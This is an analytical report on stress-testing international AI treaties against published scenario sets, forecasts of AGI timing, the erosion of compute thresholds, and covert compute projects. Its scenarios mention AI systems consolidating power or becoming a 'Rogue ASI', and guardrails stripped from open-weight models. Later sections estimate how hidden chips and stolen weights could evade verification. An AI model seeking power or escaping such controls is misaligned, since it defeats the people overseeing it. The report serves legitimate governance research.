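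In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data, and AI either becomes a cheap, useful tool or helps criminals. In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate. In one of its endings, *Silicon blackmail*, they gain so much control that even governments can't challenge them. In *Diplomacy*, a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs. *Arms Race* ends in either war, with an invasion of Taiwan, or a long standoff. *Take-off* ends either with AI systems trying to consolidate power or with advanced development spread more widely around the world.

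The criminal ending of *Plateau* shows how a tester could use one of these stories. A company publishes the weights of a powerful agent model with tamper-resistant guardrails, and by December 2027 a research collective has removed the guardrails. The United States, the European Union and China rush through matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but copies are already all over the internet. If the MIRI draft had been in force before the model was trained, it would have banned the original training run. If it took effect in 2028, it would do much less, because removing a model's guardrails probably takes under 10²² FLOP, an amount the draft lets anyone use without permission. A tester therefore has to specify when the draft takes effect.

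The staff improved the set of futures by consulting twenty outside experts, excluding anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The staff had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a lasting standoff, so the staff wrote both endings.

One of the nine parameters is a treaty, a binding agreement among at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the most powerful models. It can't be a variable in a stress test, because the testers assume their own treaty is in force in every future. They also need to be careful about assuming anything the treaty is supposed to change, such as a race between the United States and China that it is meant to stop. It is cleaner to vary things the treaty can't affect, such as how hard alignment is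 or how much compute a dangerous model needs, and then work out whether a race follows.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota used fewer variables with more values. They prepared their scenarios for a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They combined five paths for AI capabilities up to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth, with two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading actors. That gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

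- *AI Stall*, in which capabilities barely improve and AI spreads widely.
- *Precarious Precipice*, in which AI is powerful but still short of AGI.
- *Hypercompetition*, in which two or more companies or states each control an ASI.
- *Hyperpower*, in which one company, government or faction controls the only ASI.
- *Rogue ASI*, in which nobody controls it.

*Hyperpower* is the scenario that includes global tyranny. A faction uses its ASI to disable its rivals and impose its values, perhaps permanently. Because the ASI does what its owners ask, a treaty with excellent alignment rules could still fail, so the scenario tests political safeguards separately from technical ones.

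Two variations that would be especially useful for testing treaties get very little space. In one, a global ban keeps AI just below AGI. The authors say in a footnote that this plateau would be hard to maintain but could be highly prosperous, and much less precarious than one that came about naturally. In the other, which the authors list but don't write out as a story, several governments jointly control the only ASI through an international organisation. They argue elsewhere that such a body might be the best protection against tyranny, because the military superpowers inside it could threaten to retaliate against any member that tried to take over. They also warn that the body itself must be safe from capture by a small faction.

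The story would have exposed a problem with the retaliation argument. In the same scenario, whoever controls an ASI has "effective omnipotence" over everyone who doesn't. A threat of retaliation would have to stop the faction before it gained control, because afterwards the others might have no way to retaliate.

The third set relied more on individual authors. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes five scenarios that run to 2035 and range from failure to success. They were written by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher; Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO; the writers David Wood and José Cordeiro; and Jerome Glenn, who heads the project. The Millennium Project (2026) released them on 15 August in a 169-page report that also contains interviews with 55 AI experts and a discussion of how to govern AGI.

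Some of the material came from a large survey. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) says 335 people from 65 countries were surveyed, but only about two-thirds of them answered any questions. The project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) says 338 people signed in during the last six weeks of 2023 and 229 answered at least one question, though it also says 113 did not, which would leave 225. Participants could read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline.

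The survey asked about rules and institutions, not scenarios. Support for the five proposed models of global governance was lukewarm. The most popular was a body of governments, businesses, academics and campaign groups assisted by narrow AI systems, which 51% of respondents rated high or very high for effectiveness. A treaty to put the most powerful chips into a few internationally supervised computing centres, the closest of the five to the MIRI draft, got 42%. A decentralised AGI that nobody owned got 45%. These figures can help an author decide which institutions to include in a scenario, but they aren't evidence of how it would turn out.

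The project's summaries don't list any variables that the five authors had to vary. Separate authors are useful because they may disagree more than one team would, but nobody can be sure that their futures cover a particular danger unless someone assigned it.

Wood had already published a failure story, which may or may not resemble his later contribution. In *Dateline*, Wood (2024) imagines a coalition that wins signatures on three pledges: never to put dangerous weapons entirely under AI control, to have new systems audited before release, and to keep working on remote shutdown mechanisms. Politicians sign half-heartedly and ignore violations. Secretive developers outside the coalition, who have far more money, then win the race to superintelligence. Meanwhile, strongmen who gained power with the help of AI-generated disinformation rule many countries.

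That is fairly close to a future in which institutions are captured while an agreement is in force. But the pledges appear to have no inspectors or penalties, so a faction would gain little by taking them over. A treaty body that could order inspections or shut down data centres would be a more attractive target.

| Variable | Centre for Future Generations | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | The Millennium Project |
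|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Indirectly, through whether AI automates research | Indirectly, through the level AI reaches by 2030 | Not stated; stories run to 2035 |
| Takeoff speed | Rapid growth or a plateau | Fast wherever AGI arrives | Not stated |
| Number of leading developers | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Difficulty of making AI safe | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| US–China relations | Yes | Only within some scenarios | Not stated |
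| Who controls the institutions | Not a parameter | Partly: companies, states or factions | Not stated |
| Treaty in force while its institutions are captured | Not a combination the method generates | No; a jointly controlled ASI is listed but not written up | Not stated |

The table also shows a gap in the coverage of takeoff speed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave out futures in which AI progress pauses at AGI, because they expect ASI to follow almost immediately. They may be right, but a tester still needs a future in which ASI arrives fifteen years after AGI, since the parties might relax during the wait.

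### Cutting down the combinations

With three values for each of the six variables, there are 3⁶, or 729, combinations. If each took one working day, analysing a single treaty would take about three years, by which time much of the work would be out of date.

The Centre for Future Generations faced a similar problem, since its nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. It used morphological analysis, which means generating every combination and then discarding those that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. According to the centre, the UK government used the same approach for its AI scenarios for 2030. The centre's staff saved time by looking at two or three parameters at a time, because ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the combinations. For example, they excluded an American–Chinese arms race without automated AI research, because they doubted that governments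 would give AI such priority without it.

The four exclusions the centre publishes would leave 210 combinations. The staff then grouped similar stories until they had about ten, so the final set depends heavily on which differences they considered important.

Anyone borrowing these exclusions should check them first. The centre says it left out scenarios in which nobody misuses powerful open-weight models (those anyone can download) on a large scale, but the combination it published pairs open-weight models with failed guardrails. Taken literally, that would remove the misuse scenarios the staff wanted to keep. In another exclusion, the centre treats a "narrow" American lead over China as at least a year, although it defines a narrow lead as less than a year.

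An exclusion can also be printed correctly but be wrong for testing treaties. The centre excludes futures in which AI hasn't automated research and nobody knows how to align much more capable systems, because it considers alignment less urgent when AI is weaker. But a successful halt under the MIRI draft might look exactly like this for decades. Testers who copied the exclusion would discard the future the treaty is meant to bring about, and so couldn't test whether it would last.

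Cass-Beggs and da Mota used a few rules of thumb to narrow down their 30 combinations. They treated a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly the same, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure it would last. They left out AGI, which they treated as a brief stage on the way to ASI, and considered only controllable versions of the weaker systems. Those rules leave twelve combinations, from which they picked five scenarios.

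Software testers often use a more systematic method, choosing a small set of cases in which every value of each variable appears at least once with every value of each other variable. For six variables with three values each, a dozen or so futures are enough. At least one would combine a late arrival of AGI with a captured treaty body, and at least one would combine a captured body with open hostility between the United States and China. The method can miss failures that happen only when three things go wrong together. Wood warns that the biggest surprises come from events that happen almost simultaneously, so treaty testers would want to add a few futures with such events by hand.

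### Whether to attach probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. An official who reads that a future has a 3% chance may stop reading, and the 3% would be largely guesswork anyway. A scenario's probability may also depend on how readers respond to it. Wood calls his story "self-unfulfilling", meaning he hopes that reading it will lead people to prevent it.

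People with limited time and money have to decide which dangers to guard against first, and without stated probabilities they will use unstated ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside, but their own case for preparing is a fairly good argument from probability. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans.

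*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, urges governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, which needn't be probabilities. The centre's own scenarios include estimates of the largest training run each year, with initial growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* to 3.5-fold in *Take-off*. Testers need figures like these to work out when a compute threshold would start to matter, however likely the scenario is.

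Putting a probability on a whole scenario makes little sense, because every added detail makes the scenario less likely. A scenario with nine independent details, each 80% likely, has about a 13% chance of being entirely right. It is easier to discuss broad conditions, such as AGI arriving before 2030 or a faction capturing the treaty body within twenty years.

Testers need even those probabilities only when choosing between fixes or between agreements, and they should then estimate them separately for each agreement. The invented scores in the previous section used the same probability of capture for an exclusive project, a licensing system and a halt to keep the arithmetic simple. But a faction would probably try much harder to capture the only laboratory in the world allowed to build advanced AI than one of several national licensing offices.

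## Early or late arrival, fast or slow takeoff

AGI's arrival date and the speed of takeoff from AGI to ASI test different parts of a treaty, so a treaty can pass one test and fail the other. AGI could arrive in 2028 and take ten years to lead to ASI, or arrive in 2050 and lead to ASI in three months. The arrival date determines whether a treaty is in force in time and how long it has to last, so it tests the clauses on entry into force, chip registration, duration and withdrawal. Takeoff speed determines how long officials have to react when something goes wrong, so it tests the clauses on inspections, votes and emergency powers.

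Forecasters also estimate arrival and takeoff speed separately. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers. It then estimates how long it will take to go from there to AI that can match the best human experts on almost any intellectual task. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, capped this second period in his simulations at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for bottlenecks his model might be missing.

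### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They had changed their minds because METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Before that, the most bullish of the forecasters had given a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029.

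The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the panel's definition is demanding. AI has to outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. AI could replace a company's researchers well before it met that standard, so the definition explains some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, though probably not all of it.

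Neither early nor late arrival of AGI is easy to dismiss. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated the previous eighteen months of AI progress more than the experts did. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

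Forecasts also change so quickly that a treaty designed around a single date could be outdated before the first round of talks ended. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers it a bad plan either to assume there is more time than that or to have no fallback if things take longer.

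### If AGI comes early

Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that it may take "ten, twenty, or more years" to create and ratify an AGI treaty and set up a system to govern AGI. The system Glenn has in mind would cover all the relevant countries and companies, so it would presumably take longer than a deal between two governments.

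The arms-control dates in the MIRI draft give a wider range. The United States and the Soviet Union began the SALT talks in 1969 and signed the first treaty in 1972. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation before they signed it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994, for a total of twelve years, which is within Glenn's range. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years, even though the countries involved already shared a parliament and a court. Three examples can't establish an average, but they suggest that an agreement could take Glenn's ten years, or less.

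The staged plan in Appendix C of the draft has no dates, so a tester has to supply them. In the first stage, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and their governments begin research on verification. The second stage adds the disclosures and advance notices described earlier. In the third stage, the governments negotiate the limits while testing ways to check what chips are doing. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage.

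Suppose the first two stages take a year together, negotiations take as long as SALT I, ratification takes another year, and chip registration takes the 120 days the draft allows. Starting in late 2026, the parties would finish in early 2032. If negotiation and ratification took as long as they did for START I, the parties would finish in early 2040. Both schedules would finish well before AGI if it arrived in 2050, but even the faster one would finish more than four years after a 2027 arrival.

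A crisis might shorten the negotiations, but engineering is harder to speed up. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that serious cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring devices built into chips would need two to five years of development before they were secure against a competent state. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years. The draft treaty doesn't depend on these devices, since inspectors can watch the chips in person or have them switched off. A treaty could therefore start before the devices are ready if its members were willing to leave some very expensive hardware idle.

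The 120-day deadline for chip registration in Article V doesn't match the schedule in Appendix D, so one of them has to change. The schedule covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but leaves the rest until the second year. A cluster of just under 100 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about four months, so its owner could finish several runs of that size before the authorities found it.

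The more serious failure in this future is in what the treaty covers. The draft concentrates on training, on the assumption that models already in use couldn't do much to advance ASI. METR guessed in late 2026 that perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. If that is even roughly right, the assumption is already shaky. A treaty that took effect after the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher could ban every new training run and still leave the dangerous system running. The parties would also have to police how people use existing models.

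One fix is a short emergency agreement, drafted in advance, that covers only the largest clusters and limits them to approved uses from the first day. Speed matters most for these clusters because 10,000 H100s could reach the cap in 1.2 days, while 1,000 would need almost twelve days. The agreement would be crude, and if only the United States and China took part, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years.

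### If takeoff is fast

Suppose the treaty is in force, everyone running it is honest, and AI systems somewhere begin to do AI research much faster than people can. The draft's deadlines are short by arms control standards. It gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a request for clarification and five days to answer it, compared with ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drafters say even five days may be too long.

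A tester can convert these periods into research time to see how much progress fits in them. If research runs at ten times its ordinary pace, thirty days contain ten months of ordinary progress. The rate of 2 in the table below is METR's estimate for Anthropic. A rate of 50 would produce twenty years of progress in about five months, close to the "decades in a few months" that Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider possible.

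| Period in the MIRI draft | Calendar time | Research time at 2× | At 10× | At 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a suspected site, once the Council has voted | 24 hours | 2 days | 10 days | 7 weeks |
| Answer to another party's concern | 5 days | 10 days | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| Life of an emergency threshold change | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months | 4 years |
| Update of the chip register | 90 days | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12 years |
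| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The rate of 50 is a harsh test, partly because a treaty that limits chips would itself slow a takeoff. Very fast takeoffs are also less likely in the AI Futures Project's updated model, which now accounts for the need to train a new AI before a better method becomes useful. But even at a rate of 10, the parties would learn about a change in the chip register up to two and a half research years after it happened.

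The table leaves out the longest delay, the Council's vote, because the draft sets no deadline for it. The Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, and both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the team. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, or about one every 18 days. That is generous in ordinary times, but in a takeoff, a few weeks of false alarms could use up the year's allowance, and raising the limit takes another consensus vote.

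Shorter deadlines would help only up to a point, since inspectors still have to travel, look at the chips and work out what they have seen. Changing what happens while people are deciding may be more effective. The draft already does some of this. Its technical body can order a pause in a monitored training run if the model shows worrying abilities, and operators must switch off chips that inspectors can't adequately check. But either Council member can veto these decisions.

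The parties could instead agree in advance on a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in what models achieve with a given amount of compute. If it appeared, the chips at the affected sites would stop until both governments agreed to restart them, so a veto would prolong the pause instead of ending it. However, a false alarm would interrupt services that hospitals and businesses might depend on, and a government could raise one deliberately to damage its rival's economy. The governments would probably want to try this at a few sites first.

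A slow takeoff makes these deadlines much easier to meet but puts more pressure on people's resolve. If moving from AGI to ASI takes ten years, there may never be a month that feels like an emergency. The Council might face a steady stream of requests for exceptions under Article IV, each for a model only slightly more capable than the last one that turned out to be harmless. Testers should therefore try the exceptions clause on a long series of reasonable requests as well as one outrageous one.

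### If AGI comes late

A treaty that enters into force in 2030 has to last twenty years to be useful against an AGI that arrives in 2050. Some treaties have lasted longer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 lasted 32 years before the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. That record wouldn't be good enough for an ASI treaty, because Scher and colleagues consider even one ASI, built anywhere, comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

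Small annual risks add up over such a period. If a treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years. For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to be about half a percent. Nobody knows the real figure. The AI Futures Project lists the rate at which past agreements decayed as a subject for further research, and warns that an AI deal would be much bigger than its predecessors. Between 2030 and 2050 the United States will hold five presidential elections, and any of the winners could withdraw with twelve months' notice.

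Even if the treaty survives, its numbers may stop meaning what they meant when the parties signed it.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year. If the parties set a fixed compute cap, then *t* years later a training run at that cap reaches a capability that would have required *gᵗ* times as much compute at the start.

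Article II of the MIRI draft sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the danger line is a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty is signed, it is 500 times the cap and fifty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The cap stops protecting against that level of capability when *gᵗ* = 500, or after *t* = ln 500 / ln *g* years.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Run at the cap matches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run needing no permission (10²² FLOP) matches the old cap | One H100 does the work of 16 |
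|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |

The threefold rate is the historical estimate that the draft uses. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are illustrations of AI-accelerated research, not measurements, but they are not implausible. If doubling the pace of progress fits two years of improvement into one, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace then gives yearly gains of about fourfold to 27-fold, which includes both rates. The conversion is loose, because METR was estimating overall progress at one company with no treaty in force.

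The Centre for Future Generations estimates that effective capability grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. This figure is unsuitable as *g* because it combines better methods with growth in training compute, which the cap already stops.

Erosion could also be slower than the table suggests. Some methods work well only at large scale, so they would be of little use to anyone staying under the cap. If researchers need large experiments to discover better methods, banning those experiments would also slow the discoveries. The AI Futures Project treats the size of this effect as an open question. But progress can also come in jumps. Another sevenfold jump like the transformer would use up almost a third of the years that the 500-fold margin would last under steady progress.

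One of the draft's two measures against erosion is a ban on research into better methods, which would reduce *g*. For the cap to last thirty years, methods could improve by no more than about 23% a year; the historical rate is 200%. If the ban only halved the pace of progress, the cap would last about eleven years. That might be enough for Plan A, which aims to finish in 2040, but not for a halt that may have to continue for decades.

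This is a lot to ask of a research ban, which would also have serious drawbacks beyond its financial cost. The ban forbids parties to fund, teach or publish the research it covers. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. This makes new methods easier to spot, but a promising safety technique could also need official approval. The American precedent is the "born secret" rule, which automatically restricts information about nuclear weapons. Its constitutionality remains unsettled because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. A research ban that lasted thirty years would probably have to survive several such legal challenges.

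The draft's other solution is to lower the thresholds. To help officials decide when to do so, the technical body can test whether models trained within the limits are becoming more capable for the same compute. At the historical rate of improvement, the cap would have to fall threefold each year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the current threshold for requiring permission. If that threshold fell at the same rate, a single H100 could cross it in about half a day.

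At that point, officials would be supervising small jobs on single chips, and ordinary home computers would be next. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and consider doing so morally undesirable even if it were possible. Lower thresholds can therefore make up for a leaky research ban for a few years, but they can't replace the ban. The parties also can't leave threshold cuts to the draft's review conferences, which take place every three years. Methods would improve 27-fold between conferences at the historical rate, and more than 4,000-fold if they improved sixteenfold a year.

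### If the danger never comes

AI progress might also level off below AGI, with or without a treaty. The treaty would then prevent nothing, and should be judged by how much it burdens its members. The drafters acknowledge several downsides, including beneficial AI that never gets built, secrets leaked through inspections, losses to industry and financial markets, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

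Inspections would probably be relatively cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that monitoring technology would add $10 million to $100 million to the price of a $10 billion data centre. The loss from going without better AI could be much larger, depending on how far AI would have advanced before levelling off. If the treaty froze development a year before a natural plateau, people would lose fairly little, since they could keep using existing models. If AI had ten more good years ahead of it, they might lose new medicines and a great deal of income. Any estimate of the loss would be a guess, because the treaty would prevent people from finding out how far AI would have advanced.

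None of the drafters' conditions for lifting the treaty's restrictions covers the possibility that ASI was never within reach. The best evidence for this would be a series of larger training runs that produced little improvement, but the treaty bans those runs. Its parties would therefore find it hard to tell whether the treaty had halted progress or progress had plateaued on its own.

A fixed expiry date would limit the burden, but it would be dangerous if AGI were merely late, since the parties would have to renew the treaty just when people had become tired of it. Alternatively, the parties could raise the cap in small steps under close supervision, perhaps threefold at a time, and stop if capabilities start to climb. This resembles Plan A's shared ceiling. It imposes little burden in a plateau, but it gives up some of the safety margin if there isn't one. The conditional treaty would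 be even less of a burden, because it requires no pause until auditors see an unacceptable risk, but that would also make it one of the weakest agreements in a fast takeoff.

### The argument for acting early

People who want governments to start now, despite all this uncertainty, usually rely on some version of the following argument:

1. AGI might arrive within a few years.
2. A working treaty takes years to negotiate and put into operation.
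3. A treaty that comes after AGI protects people much less than one that comes before it.
4. Being too late would be far worse, and harder to undo, than being too early.
5. Governments should therefore start now, even if they think AGI is probably decades away.

The first premise requires only a modest probability. Someone who agrees with Naam that the forecasts go beyond what the evidence supports could still accept it, unless they think the chance is close to zero. The arms-control record reasonably supports the second premise, although a crisis could speed things up.

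For the third premise, Scher and colleagues argue that waiting lets chips spread, gives governments time to build secret facilities, and makes it more likely that somebody trains a model that is dangerous just to run. Their argument seems right for a treaty that mainly limits training. It is less clear for one that mainly regulates how people use AI, since regulators would understand the systems better if they waited.

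Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. An early treaty may lock in bad rules. The Centre for Future Generations has this worry about the EU's AI Act, which it calls potentially premature and difficult to amend. The MIRI draft could have the same problem, because it limits training, while some recent gains have come from letting models compute for longer when they answer. If that continues, the treaty's inspectors, budget and twenty years of case law would be devoted to training compute when another measure mattered more.

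The drafters reply that the technical body can change definitions and thresholds without a full amendment. This helps with outdated numbers. It helps less if the whole approach is wrong, because fundamental revisions need consensus on the Council, and each member can also veto the smaller changes. The drafters consider the difficulty of amendment a strength because it protects the rules from short-term pressure to weaken them, but it would protect bad rules equally well. The parties to the NPT have never amended it and have had to adapt it through review conferences instead.

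The objection is strong against signing detailed, permanent rules now, but much weaker against preparing for them. Governments could find out where the large clusters are, train inspectors, test verification equipment and keep a draft ready. Most of this would be useful under any of the proposed agreements, and little of it would be hard to reverse. It would also shorten the delays that leaders couldn't remove by negotiation even if they were frightened, especially the two to five years for secure monitoring devices.

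Preparation also carries a risk, because a government that can see a treaty coming has more time to hide chips from it. Scher and colleagues mention this when they discuss registering chips in stages.

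## Hidden projects and the collapse of an agreement

The tests of deadlines and thresholds assumed that every party was trying to comply. But a party could break the agreement in secret or leave it openly, and either way it might gain decisive power, meaning a lead in AI so large that nobody else could stop it. Inspectors would have to find a secret project in time. If a party left openly, they might know where every chip is and still be unable to stop the owner from using them.

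### Declared and undeclared computing

To verify limits on AI, inspectors have to check that declared data centres are doing what their operators claim, and that the models trained there meet the agreed rules. They also have to make sure that nobody is secretly doing large-scale computing, whether in a declared data centre during hours that its records don't explain or in an undeclared building.

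Good results at declared sites can create false confidence that there is no undeclared activity. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared under the NPT and reported no serious problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of which had been at the same site they were visiting.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, which could, for example, keep a tamper-proof record of a chip's work or stop it running unless someone renews its licence. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, which could record the data passing between them or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.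 The MIRI draft's interviews with researchers also rely on people.

Independence matters because it forces a cheat to defeat every layer separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six layers misses a violation half the time. If the misses are independent, all six will miss it only once in 64 cases. If one weakness defeats several layers at once, such as a host government's control of both the building and the staff, the chance that all six miss it is much higher.

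A hidden data centre is a case of this kind. Chips that inspectors don't know about would have no monitoring devices attached, and older chips have no suitable security features. That could leave only the three layers that rely on people, which on the same assumption would all miss the site one time in eight. The true odds might be better, because inspectors would also have sales records, satellite images and electricity data. But a stress test that credits a treaty with all six layers would probably overstate its chance of finding a hidden site.

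Much of the equipment for the declared sites doesn't exist yet either. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own assessment of verification concedes this. He also objects to calling the system "trustless", since each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the body that settles disputes. This objection seems right, although verification can reduce how much trust an agreement needs.

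### Plan A's covert-project analysis

The most quantitative published test of cheating appears to be the AI Futures Project's analysis of a Chinese covert project under Plan A. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, summarises how the governments in the story look for chips. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and within a year every company with more than about 2,800 has accounted for its stock. About 1% of sales still cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. Analysts later trace half of these to data centres they find in satellite images. For the rest, the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

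Accounts of the plan differ on how much stays hidden. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the searchers would locate 98.5% of chips, and he credits the figure to the plan's supplement on covert projects. Hamamoto found that in the main text, each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. One of Plan A's authors has said that the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029.

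These figures may be compatible. Alexander writes at one point that the United States could locate 98.5% of *China's* chips, and if China had about 33 million, the missing 1.5% would be about 500,000. But a tester shouldn't assume that a cheating state would hide only 500,000. If the main text's 1% allowance refers to the whole world's chips, a state could hide 2 million H100-equivalents without exceeding it.

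To succeed, a covert project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The scenario puts the chance of this at less than 10%, according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on the AI Futures Project's post about further work. One author has similarly estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The same author thought it much more likely, at about 50%, that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then.

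The 10% figure depends on several assumptions besides the number of chips. The AI Futures Project expects the monitoring of legal AI systems to stop cheats from secretly using the best ones for research. It also expects lie detectors and better verification to rule out any remaining covert project by 2040. Its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it remains substantially uncertain. It thinks more work could improve the analysis a lot.

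### How a shortage of chips slows research

The covert project struggles mainly because it has so few chips. The organisation's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

The estimate comes from a simplified model in which a project's capability grows as it uses compute for training, and grows faster when its software is better. Software improves through research, which also needs compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. A cut in compute therefore slows both training and the research that would make training more efficient.

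At first, a tenfold cut in compute slows a hidden project's progress by the full factor of ten. The project then recovers some of its speed, because its software keeps improving while its training compute stays flat. But to reach any given level of capability, it needs better software than a project with more chips would, so by that point it has used up more of the easy ideas for improving it.

Under the model's assumptions, the slowdown *N* from a *k*-fold cut works out as

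*N* = *kᵃ*, where *a* = (ε + β) / (1 + β).

Here ε measures how strongly research effort depends on compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, *a* is close to 1 and a tenfold cut in compute makes progress ten times slower. If they hardly get harder to find at all, *a* is close to ε and progress slows only as much as research effort falls. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut means *a* is about 0.78.

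The covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents. About half of the world's 200 million are used for AI research, so the gap is 200-fold. Extending the estimate to that gap gives a slowdown of about 62-fold (200^0.78), and the ends of the 80% interval give 18-fold and 120-fold. This is a rough calculation, not an estimate published by the AI Futures Project. It assumes that ε stays constant across a 200-fold range, and the modellers are wary of assuming this even for a tenfold cut today.

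The true slowdown could be larger or smaller than the model estimates. The model treats AI development as one continuous training run, so the poorer project never has to start again from scratch. In reality it might, which would slow it further. But when the modellers simulated a tenfold cut two years before the arrival of an automated coder, the median slowdown fell to about 5.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. One possible benchmark is all the chips used for AI research worldwide, but these belong to many companies that partly duplicate each other's work. One author has described the covert project as having about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If that refers to the same 500,000 chips, the companies had about 15 million. The table applies the formula to both benchmarks and then to a larger hidden stock of chips. The calculations use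 a takeoff time of one year at full speed, roughly as in the AI Futures Project's scenario of an unrestrained race.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compared with | Gap | Slowdown (range) | Length of takeoff | With stolen weights from three-quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | All AI research, 100 million | 200× | 62 (18–120) | 62 years | 15 years |
| 500,000 | Leading companies, 15 million | 30× | 14 (6–22) | 14 years | 3.5 years |
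| 2 million | Leading companies, 15 million | 7.5× | 5 (3–6) | 5 years | 1.2 years |

The middle row's figure of 14 years is the closest to what the plan's authors seem to expect. A reader calculated from the scenario's dates that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after the pause takes full effect. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that 62 years is too optimistic to plan around. The bottom row is more worrying because changing only the number of hidden chips brings the result well within Plan A's ten-year schedule.

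### Leaks and theft

The last column of the table shows why stolen model weights matter so much. A thief who copies a model three-quarters of the way through takeoff, measured in full-speed time, has only the last three months of full-speed progress left to make at a slower pace, and the stolen model could help with the research. In Plan A, guards search people for storage devices as they leave the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project calls it "somewhat loadbearing" that the parties can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. If they can't, training is meant to stay paused.

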